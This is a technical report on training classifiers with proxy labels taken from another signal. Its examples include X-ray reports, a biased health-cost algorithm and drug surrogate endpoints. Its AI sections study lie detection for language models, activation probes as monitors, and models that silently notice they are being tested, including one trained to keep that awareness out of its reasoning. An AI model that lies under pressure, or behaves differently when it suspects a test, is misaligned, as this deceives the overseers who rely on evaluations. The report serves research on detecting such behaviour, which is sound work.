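# Classifiers trained on proxy labels from another signal, and their validity under distribution shift

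## Labels from one signal, a classifier that reads another

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as scans into normal and abnormal, or e-mails into spam and not spam. Most classifiers learn from examples. A training program takes thousands of cases, each with a label giving its class, and adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels. Normally a person supplies these labels after looking at the same scan or e-mail that the classifier will read.

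Sometimes labeling cases directly is impossible or too expensive, so developers take the labels from a different measurement of the same case. Hospitals hold large stores of X-ray images, each with a short report by a radiologist. A few lines of code can search the reports for words that begin with "pneumo" and label each one "normal" or "abnormal". An image classifier then trains on the X-rays with those labels, without ever reading the reports. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, built classifiers this way for chest and knee X-rays, CT scans of the head and recordings of brain activity. They call the approach cross-modal weak supervision, and other fields have other names for it. In this report, it is called proxy-label distillation, which means training a classifier on one signal to reproduce labels that come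 from another.

### The five parts

The same arrangement can serve to detect lies by a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. A developer asks the model a factual question in a neutral way: was the US poverty rate in 2020 above 5%? The model answers that it was. The developer then opens a new conversation, casts the model as press officer to a politician who claims to have all but ended poverty, and puts the question again. This time the model answers that the rate was below 5%. The two answers contradict each other, so a script labels the second conversation "lie". After some thousands of such pairs, a classifier trains on the pressured conversations alone, each with its label. (The question about poverty comes from MASK, a test of honesty in language models by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*; the press officer is made up.)

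| Part | Symbol | Chest X-rays | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the property one wants to know | Y | the chest is abnormal | the model is lying |
| Label signal: the data behind the label | Z | the radiologist's report | the neutral answer, set beside the pressured one |
| Proxy label: the stand-in for the target | Ỹ = g(Z) | "abnormal" if a word in the report begins with "pneumo" | "lie" if the answers contradict each other |
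| Input signal: what the classifier reads | X | the image | the pressured conversation |
| Data met in use | X′ | next year's patients | conversations with real users |

Teng, Kulkarni and McGloin (2019), in *Model enhancement and personalization using weakly supervised learning for multi-modal mobile sensing*, draw the set-up as a diagram in which the truth Y gives rise to two separate measurements, X and Z. A fixed labelling rule g turns Z into Ỹ, and the learner gets only pairs (X, Ỹ), never (X, Y). In their model, X and Z are related only through Y. Radiology roughly fits this model, though a radiologist writes the report while looking at the image. Lie detection fits less well because the pressured answer is part of both X and Z. The label comes from comparing that answer with a neutral one, which the classifier does not receive.

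In practice g compares several replies. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A second language model records which value of the proposition each answer commits to, and a program compares the recorded values. A case counts as "no belief" if the neutral answers are missing or inconsistent, and as "evasive" if the model avoids a clear statement under pressure, and neither is treated as a lie. Anyone training a two-class classifier on these labels has to decide whether to group the evasive cases with the honest ones or exclude them. The comparison doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest by this definition. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) builds training labels from the same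 comparison, but in a later step another language model uses the correct answer to remove borderline cases.

### Why the label signal is missing when the classifier runs

Researchers usually take labels from another signal because hand labelling is expensive. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that a large hand-labelled medical training set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more per task. For bleeding in the brain, by contrast, one radiology fellow wrote seven rules over the text reports with several hours of help from a computer science student, and the rules labelled 4,000 scans. The method rests on the assumption that it is far easier to write a rule that finds a mention of a disease in a report than one that finds the disease in an image. The reports are available for training but not when the classifier runs, because one of its uses is to decide which scans a radiologist should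 read first, and a report exists only after a radiologist has read the scan.

A phone's satellite positioning receiver gives good evidence of whether its owner is driving or walking, but in tracking mode it draws too much current to stay on all day. Simple motion sensors can stay on, so Teng and colleagues use the sensors that need more power, whenever they happen to be on, to label data for a classifier that reads the low-power ones. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, study gene-perturbation experiments with no direct measurement of how well each perturbation worked, so they infer it from the cells' RNA. They use the term "supervision drift" for a hazard of such labels, which is that the relationship between the input and the label can change from one context to another.

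For lies, the obstacle to rebuilding the label is mostly access. Someone who wants to know whether a conversation contains a lie has the conversation, but would also need to identify each claim at issue, get access to the same version of the same model, and ask it several neutral questions about each claim. This may be impossible if the conversation comes from another company's product, and only whoever runs the model can see its internal computations.

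### Neighbouring schemes

Proxy-label distillation is similar in name to ordinary knowledge distillation, in which a small model, the student, trains to match the output of a large model, the teacher, on the same input. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained ten speech-recognition networks and then taught a single network of the same design to match their average output. It classified 60.8% of the short sound frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single network with ordinary training. The student's input contained every cue that the ten networks used, whereas in proxy-label distillation the student's input, X, may not contain the decisive cue.

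Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2015), in *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer*, extended distillation to two kinds of input. They had a good network for colour photographs but very few labels for depth-camera images, so they trained a depth network to reproduce the colour network's internal description of the same scene. They treat Hinton's method as the special case in which the two kinds of image are the same. The depth network learns to reproduce a long list of numbers rather than a yes-or-no label, but its training depends just as much on having both signals for the same case. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation without Paired Data* (2026) points out that such paired data is often costly or unavailable.

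Weak supervision means training on imperfect labels of any origin. In *Data Programming* (2016), users write short programs that each label part of the data, with errors and overlaps. Weak supervision doesn't require a second signal. For example, a rule that marks every e-mail containing "lottery" as spam uses the same text as the spam classifier.

Distant supervision takes its labels from a database of known facts. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) used Freebase, a public database, to train a program that extracts relations from text. If Freebase lists Nantes as a place in France, any sentence that names both becomes a training example for "France contains Nantes". This works well for text like "Richmond, the capital of Virginia", but a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped French Protestants gets the same kind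 of label despite containing almost no geographic information.

Learning with privileged information keeps the true label. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which each training case consists of a biopsy image, an oncologist's report on it and the correct class, cancerous or healthy. The report makes learning faster but is unavailable when the classifier is used. The paper's own method first trains a teacher to predict the class from the report, then trains an image classifier partly on the teacher's predictions and partly on the correct classes. Without the correct classes in the second step, the method becomes proxy-label distillation.

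Self-training uses no second signal Z. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) describes how a classifier learns from a few labelled cases, predicts labels for the others, adds its most confident predictions to the training set and trains again. An X-ray classifier built this way would learn from its own guesses, with no reports to check them against.

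*General Supervision via Probabilistic Transformations* (Mazuelas and Pérez, 2019) classifies supervision schemes by how training examples differ from test examples. With noisy labels, the features are the same but some training labels are wrong. Privileged information adds features to the training examples that are unavailable at test time, without changing the labels. Proxy-label distillation has both differences, so results from either literature need some care when applied to it.

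### Black-box and white-box access

When a classifier judges an AI model's behaviour, the choice of X depends on who is judging. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each word. The company that runs the model can record them, but an ordinary customer gets only text. Here, a black-box classifier is one that reads only the judged model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method also uses the activations or the weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a lie-detection contest of July 2026 with one leaderboard for each kind of access. Access can also fall between these two kinds. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists work on four detectors. One judges the model's written reasoning, one uses the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and two read activations.

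Many authors instead use "black box" for a system whose own workings are hidden. *Label Forensics* (2025) applies the term to text classifiers that circulate on the web without documentation, so that a user cannot tell what concept each label stands for. A script that searches transcripts for a list of suspicious phrases is a black-box classifier in the access sense but not in this one, since anyone can read the list. A large language model fine-tuned to spot lies in transcripts is a black box in both senses.

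The standard white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses the simplest kind, a logistic regression. Suppose a model had three activations instead of thousands, with values 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and the trained probe had weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns this sum s into 0.62, the probe's estimate of the probability of a lie.

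A probe can supply proxy labels for a classifier that reads text, or it can be trained on proxy labels from such a classifier. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach. Llama Guard, a text classifier, labels each prompt and completion as safe or unsafe, and a probe learns to predict that label from the activations of the model that wrote the completion.

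### Scoring a classifier

Most classifiers give a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Suppose a classifier gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. AUROC is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

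Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, depends on a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches two of the three lies and clears one of the two honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. At 0.65, it still catches two lies but clears both honest answers, which raises balanced accuracy to 83%. The scores and the AUROC are the same in both cases. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because a badly placed threshold can make a good ranking look poor. Users still have to find a good threshold, even when the AUROC is high.

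Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. If 5 conversations in 100 contain a lie, a classifier that labels every conversation honest is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, is 50%. Balanced accuracy can also mislead because it ignores how rare lies are. A classifier that is right on 80% of lies and 80% of honest conversations has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but it would flag 4 of the 5 lies and 19 of the 95 honest conversations, so most of its flags would be false.

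### Agreement with the label, agreement with the target

Each of these scores compares the classifier with a set of labels. Measuring agreement with the proxy label Ỹ is easy, because the developer can set aside some of the labelled cases before training and test on them. Measuring agreement with the target Y requires trusted labels, which come from the best available check of the target. For a scan, that check may be a clinician's reading of the image. For the phone, it is the owner's answer, which Teng and colleagues call the most accurate kind of label and an expensive one. For lies, it might be the judgment of a person who studies both conversations and the facts. In the work on brain bleeds, clinicians hand-labelled 170 scans and used them to tune the rules and the training settings. Tuning on a set inflates the results on that set, so a final check needs fresh cases.

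A classifier's agreement with its proxy labels can differ greatly from its accuracy about lying. Suppose the proxy label is right about lying in 80 of 100 conversations, and the classifier matches the proxy label in 90. If the 10 disagreements are all in conversations where the proxy label is right, the classifier is right about lying in 70. If they are all in conversations where the proxy label is wrong, the classifier is right in 90, which is more than the 80 it would get by copying the proxy labels perfectly. Testing against the proxy labels gives 90 in both cases, so trusted labels are needed to distinguish them.

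## The gap between the proxy label and the target

A classifier that reproduces the proxy label in every new case is right about the target exactly as often as the label is. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a thought experiment based on this idea, the Oracle Test, which they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues. The developer imagines an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly, then lists the concerns that remain. For example, an oracle that predicts a radiologist's report would still miss a pneumonia that the radiologist overlooked. More training cases or a better classifier would only bring the developer closer to the oracle. Random label errors may average out in training, but the errors in this section follow patterns that a classifier can learn.

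Guerdan and colleagues split the developer's work into a measurement step and a prediction step. The developer first chooses a rule that turns recorded data into a stand-in for the target (the rule g of the previous section), then trains a classifier to reproduce that stand-in. Held-out proxy labels can test only the prediction step. Researchers often skip the measurement step. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who make decisions with help from a predictive model, and in 66 of them the researchers assumed that the proxy and the target were the same.

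### Construct validity

Many targets are constructs, meaning properties that no instrument records directly, such as job performance or the toxicity of an online comment. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the intended construct. It differs from reliability, which is how consistent the measurement is. The script that searches X-ray reports for "pneumo" is perfectly reliable, since it always gives the same report the same label, but it marks "no sign of pneumonia" as abnormal.

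When researchers can't observe the target directly, they collect indirect evidence. They check whether the label agrees with other measures of the same construct, which for pneumonia might be a second radiologist's opinion or a laboratory test. They also check for discriminant validity, which means that the label doesn't follow things that ought to be irrelevant, such as the make of the scanner. Predictive validity means that the label is correlated with another outcome known to be related to the construct, often a later one. For example, patients labelled as having pneumonia should need antibiotics more often in the following days.

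When several proxies exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one and testing its predictions against the others. Good results are evidence for the proxy, but two proxies can also agree because they share an error. For example, a patient's number of doctor visits and cost of care both depend on how easily the patient can get to a doctor.

### Five sources of bias in the label

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "target variable bias" for systematic differences between the target and its recorded proxy, and trace it to five sources. Most of their examples come from tools that help officials make decisions about people.

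**Outcome measurement error** means that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the target. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only whether the police arrested the defendant again. Someone who reoffends and is never caught is labeled in the training data as not having reoffended. This error can affect any label, whereas the other four sources arise only when a decision about a case can change its outcome.

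**Intervention effects** occur when an earlier decision changed the outcome that now serves as the label. Suppose a school tutors struggling pupils, and most of them pass their exams. A classifier trained on the results will learn that such pupils are likely to pass, and a school that relies on it would withdraw the tutoring they need. The exam records are accurate, but the school's target is whether the pupils would have passed without tutoring.

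**Selective labels** are missing for some decisions. A court can observe a new arrest only among defendants whom a judge released, and nobody knows what the others would have done. (Belief checks for lies leave a similar hole, because a model with inconsistent neutral answers gets neither label.)

**Selection bias** occurs when the features of a case influenced the earlier decision that determined whether it was labelled, so the labelled cases are an unrepresentative sample. If judges denied bail more often to one group, the records contain fewer outcomes for that group, and a model trained on them predicts that group's new arrests less accurately.

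**Confounding** occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome. A doctor sees an alarming heart trace and orders a treatment, and the patient dies anyway. If the records include the treatment and the death but not the trace, the treatment looks dangerous. The usual statistical corrections can't fully remove this bias, because they require the missing variable.

Better data can help with the last four sources. For example, the school could follow some pupils who had no tutoring, and the hospital could add the heart traces to its records. But extra cases don't fix measurement error, because they repeat the same mistake.

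### Health-care cost as a label for health need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had unusually good access to its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict. The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year. The target is health need and the proxy label is cost. The label signal is the following year's claims, which don't exist yet when the software runs.

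Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of health because a patient must see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the team also compared clinical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients.

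To see what this meant for admission to the programme, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted its own label, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The gap was between cost and need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. All of them had insurance, but earlier research suggests other possible reasons for the difference, including difficulty reaching a clinic, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The software didn't use race as an input, but this didn't prevent the disparity because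 the difference was already in the label.

The team then trained three new models with the same inputs and procedure, each on a different label. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
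| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well, so cost would have passed an overall test of agreement with other measures. But the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubles between the top row and the bottom one. Doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected little of this difference. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the score.

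Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank Black patients too low on need, so a better classifier couldn't have closed this gap. More data of the same kind didn't help either. After the team contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The team and the company then kept the inputs and the training procedure but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper appeared, they were working on a label based on several measures of health and hoped to use it in a later version of the product.

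### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug trials had this problem long before machine learning. A trial that measures deaths or lasting disability needs many patients and years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, is the standard warning against relying on a proxy. People who develop frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats, believing this would prevent deaths. The CAST investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to the drug or a placebo. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on the placebo, so the investigators stopped those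 treatments early. Extra beats did signal danger in untreated patients, but the drugs that suppressed them harmed patients in some other way.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal condition for when a surrogate can replace the true endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, sets it out in terms of a hazard λ(t), the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. Let S be the surrogate up to that time and A the treatment that the patient received. The central requirement is

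λ(t | S, A) = λ(t | S).

Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must give no further information about the patient's risk. The surrogate must also predict the endpoint, so λ(t | S) must differ from λ(t). Finally, any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of the true endpoint.

An invented example shows how a surrogate can predict well and still fail. Suppose 5% of patients with suppressed beats die, compared with 10% of the rest. A drug suppresses the beats in 80% of patients, and a placebo in 20%. If the drug affects survival only through the beats, 6% of patients on the drug die (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 9% on the placebo. Suppose the drug also poisons the heart, adding 6 percentage points to the risk of every patient who takes it. Then 12% of patients on the drug die, more than the 9% on the placebo. In both the drug and placebo groups, patients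 with suppressed beats still do better than the others, so the surrogate still predicts death. But Prentice's central requirement fails, because a patient with suppressed beats has an 11% risk on the drug and a 5% risk on the placebo.

Researchers usually test a weaker version of Prentice's condition, which has four parts. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies it to multiple sclerosis, to test whether relapses in the first year can stand in for lasting disability at two years. The treatment must significantly improve both the surrogate and the true endpoint, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the true endpoint must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. The last part is awkward, since an effect can lose significance just because the trial was small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time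 surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason a single trial can rarely confirm Prentice's condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition itself a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate must account for the whole effect of the treatment.

The condition is useful for thinking about proxy labels, even as an ideal. The test in the health-cost study has the same form, with race in place of the treatment and the risk score in place of the surrogate. The score failed this test because race still carried information about health among patients with the same score.

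The CAST investigators could detect the harm only by counting deaths, the target, instead of heartbeats, the proxy. More accurate heart monitoring or a larger trial with the same proxy could not have revealed it. Measuring the target directly is possible when the target is death, though it is slow and expensive.

### Labels for unspoken awareness of a test

A language model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than with real users. Developers therefore want to know how often a model notices that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the usual method is to have a second language model search this reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test". A transcript with such a statement gets the label "noticed". This method misses cases where the model notices the test but doesn't write that down.

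Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI figures for two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. When testers asked the models after the interaction, the rate of identifying a test rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Labels based on spontaneous mentions alone would suggest that the newer model notices tests much less often. In Prentice's terms, the model version may carry information about noticing that the label leaves out. Asking afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question changes the input, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, and a model may work out that it was in a test only when asked.

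Anthropic has tried to use activations to measure whether a model has noticed a test but not said so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions that allowed a better reconstruction earned a higher reward in training. To judge a transcript from Opus 4.6, the team took the activations at 50 random points in the model's responses and had a grader read their descriptions. The transcript counted as "aware" if any description referred to a test.

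Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of cases on a test for destructive actions while coding, there were signs that the model was aware of being tested, although it did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on Anthropic's website from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

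These figures are estimates from another proxy, since nobody can observe what the model believes. The descriptions sometimes contain plainly false claims about the text the model has read, so they may also be wrong about its reasoning. The method flagged two sessions in a sample of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because the topic of testing triggered a label meant for the belief that one is being tested. However, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect the belief, the measure changed as expected. For example, it fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic. The low rate in ordinary conversations also makes it unlikely that false alarms explain most of the 16% and 26%.

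Evidence from other models is harder to interpret. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six openly available models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated questions in the MASK honesty test from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the MASK questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test. MASK questions differ from ordinary prompts in many ways, and a probe can detect such a difference even if the model has drawn no conclusion from it. The probe results therefore don't show that the models silently noticed the test in all those cases.

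Heidari and colleagues also compared the two measures prompt by prompt. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the score for written awareness stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than with a random direction in the activations. But when they pushed a model's activations towards the "evaluator" side, its written awareness rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The probe's direction can therefore influence what a model writes even though the probe's score doesn't predict which prompts will make the model mention a test.

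Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. They then trained it to keep the symbol and any talk of testing out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard set of multiple-choice questions and in 14.8% of answers to real users' prompts. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model it was being evaluated raised the symbol's rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

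Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol as the label to test ten probes and two other kinds of tool for reading activations, and none recovered the label reliably. They conclude that current tools can't dependably detect unspoken awareness. But the label itself may explain part of the failure. In simulated office scenarios, the original model wrote that it suspected a test in 13.5% of cases, while the retrained model used the symbol in only 0.4%, even when the instructions told it that it was being evaluated.

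Even a search that found every explicit mention of a test in the written reasoning would miss cases where the model noticed a test without mentioning it. Searching more transcripts would miss them too. Only a better label can close this gap. The hospital had health records and the CAST investigators could count deaths, but developers have no validated label to switch to. Until they do, a black-box classifier trained on the written label will treat silent noticing as not noticing. If a new version of the model notices more tests but mentions them less often, the training data will show fewer noticed tests, which will look like an improvement.

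## What the classifier can learn from a signal it never sees

Even with perfect labels, a classifier's accuracy is limited by the information in its input. Suppose a developer has a check that detects lies without error, and uses it to label a large set of conversations, half of which contain a lie. Half of the lies leave a trace in the text, such as contradictory answers, and the rest read exactly like honest answers. The developer then uses these labels to train a classifier that reads only the text.

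Out of 100 of these conversations, 25 contain a lie with a trace, 25 contain a lie without one, and 50 are honest. The classifier can learn to recognise the 25 with a trace, but it can't distinguish between the other 75, a third of which are lies. It does best by labelling all 75 honest, which gets 25 + 50 = 75 of the 100 conversations right, an accuracy of 75%. The AUROC is also 0.75. When a random lie is paired with a random honest conversation, half the time the lie has a trace and scores higher, and half the time the two scores are tied, which counts as half a win (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). More labelled conversations would only give the classifier a more precise estimate of the fraction of lies among the 75 without a trace.

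### The average label

Training leads to that one-third because of how it penalises mistakes. Under the usual penalty, log loss, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of q pays −ln q. Suppose a share p of the conversations that look alike have the label "lie", and the classifier gives each of them a probability q of being a lie. The average penalty is then

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

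which is smallest when q = p. With p = 1/3, the penalty is 0.84 at q = 0.1, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.64 at q = 1/3. The best possible classifier therefore gives each input x the average proxy label of all cases with that input:

f*(x) = E[Ỹ | X = x].

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove a more general version for labels that are themselves probabilities. They study language models that learn from a copy of themselves with extra information, but the result covers any pair of signals. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how far the probabilities q are from the probabilities p and is zero when they match. Let t be the label probabilities that a teacher derives from the label signal, t̄ their average over all cases with the same input, and s the probabilities of a student that sees only the input. On average over all cases,

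KL(t‖s) = KL(t‖t̄) + KL(t̄‖s).

The proof splits ln(t/s) into ln(t/t̄) + ln(t̄/s) and averages over cases with the same input, which replaces the t that weights the second term with t̄. Since KL(t‖t̄) doesn't involve the student, training can only reduce KL(t̄‖s). A student too small to match t̄ exactly still has t̄ as its target, but ends up further from it.

KL(t‖t̄) equals the information the label signal adds about the label once the input is known. In the lie example, a label starts with one bit of uncertainty. The text removes 0.31 bits on average, and the remaining 0.69 bits are available only from the label signal.

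### Soft labels and the distillation loss

A label can say more than "lie" or "honest". If a probe puts the probability of a lie at 0.62, the developer can round this up to "lie", a hard label, or keep the 0.62 as a soft label. Hinton and colleagues set out the standard way to train on soft labels, and Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*, write down the version for two signals. In the terms used here, the steps are:

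1. Run the teacher on the label signal of a training case to get a raw score zᵢ for each class i.
2. Convert the scores into probabilities with the formula exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature gives softer labels. Scores of 4 for "lie" and 0 for "honest" become a 98% probability of a lie at T = 1, 88% at T = 2 and 73% at T = 4.
3. Run the student on the input signal of the same case and soften its scores with the same T.
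4. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities and multiply it by T². Without this factor, the soft labels would have less influence at higher temperatures, because their effect on the student shrinks in proportion to 1/T².
5. If the case has a trusted label Y, add the student's ordinary log loss on that label, at a temperature of 1.
6. Adjust the student to reduce the total, and repeat with more cases. After training, run the student at a temperature of 1.

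The total loss is

L = (1 − λ) · logloss(Y, s(X; 1)) + λ · T² · KL(t(Z; T) ‖ s(X; T)),

where λ sets the balance between the trusted labels and the teacher. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels than on the soft ones. A developer with no trusted labels has to set λ to 1. With hard labels and T = 1, the KL term is just the ordinary log loss on the proxy label.

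Soft labels can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the 10,000 test images. When they also trained it to match the soft labels of a larger network, the teacher, it made 74 errors, close to the teacher's 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they raised its built-in score for the class "3" by an amount chosen on the test set, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's soft labels on other digits, which showed, for example, which 2s look a little like a 3. With only two classes, a soft label is a single number and can convey only the teacher's confidence.

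Temperature can distort the student's probabilities when the two signals differ. Suppose the teacher assigns 98% probability to the right class in each of the 75 conversations that look alike, so that the average probability of a lie across its labels is 34%. A student that matches the softened labels at T = 2 and then runs at T = 1 gives about 26% instead. Anyone who wants to read the student's scores as probabilities has to correct them with trusted labels.

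### Why a better teacher may not give a better student

In early work on distillation between two kinds of image, Gupta and colleagues trained a depth network to match a colour network's internal descriptions of the same scenes. They used 10,000 pairs of colour and depth frames from a Kinect sensor and minimised the squared distance between the two networks' descriptions. They then fine-tuned the depth network to find objects in depth images. It reached 41.7% on mean average precision, a standard measure for this task, compared with 34.2% for the best earlier method. In a separate comparison, using a stronger colour network as the teacher raised the depth network's score from 30.0% to 32.2%.

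Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, found cases where giving the teacher a signal the student lacks doesn't help the student. In one experiment, the student learned to recognise digits from sound. Adding images to the teacher's input raised the teacher's accuracy from 84.6% to 91.6%, but the student's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.7%. In another, the student learned to label the parts of a room from colour images. Adding depth to the teacher's colour input raised the teacher's score from 46.4% to 51.0%, but the student's score fell from 48.0% to 47.8%. The differences between students are small, but the teachers' large improvements clearly didn't carry over.

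To explain this, Xue and colleagues divide the features that determine the label into those present in both signals and those present in only one. In their example, a video shows a guitarist while a violinist plays off screen. A teacher given the sound can label the clip "violin", but a student given only the picture can't learn to. The researchers hypothesize that distillation works better when a larger share of the features that determine the label is present in both signals. If d₀ features are shared, and d₁ and d₂ are found only in the first and second signal respectively, the share is γ = d₀/(d₀ + d₁ + d₂).

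They tested this on artificial data, where they could set γ. One teacher used all the features in its own signal, and the other used only the shared ones.

| γ | Teacher with all its features | Its student | Teacher with shared features only | Its student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 64.8% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.50 | 89.6% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
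| 0.75 | 89.7% | 76.5% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 76.5% |

In every row, the less accurate teacher produced the more accurate student. This is compatible with the result about averages. With unlimited data, label variation from features the student lacks would average out and not reduce its accuracy. That variation probably acts like noise when data is limited, and a teacher restricted to shared features adds less of it.

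Results on real data are similar. Xue and colleagues used a sound network to teach an image network to recognize emotions in recordings of actors, and the image network reached 77.2% accuracy. When they disabled the sound network's features that seemed least related to the images, the image network's accuracy rose slightly, to 78.3%. Disabling the same share of features at random reduced it to 64.8%, and disabling those that seemed most related to the images reduced it to 42.7%.

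Xie and colleagues propose a test for predicting whether a teacher will help, based on mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. They expect distillation to help when the teacher's internal description of a case shares more information with the student's description than the student's description shares with the correct label. In one experiment, the teacher read plain handwritten digits and the student read the same digits blended into photographs. At a temperature of 3, the teacher raised the student's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. When the researchers blurred the teacher's images just enough that this condition no longer held, the teacher lowered the student's accuracy by 17.6 points. With more blur, the teacher lowered accuracy by 46.2 points.

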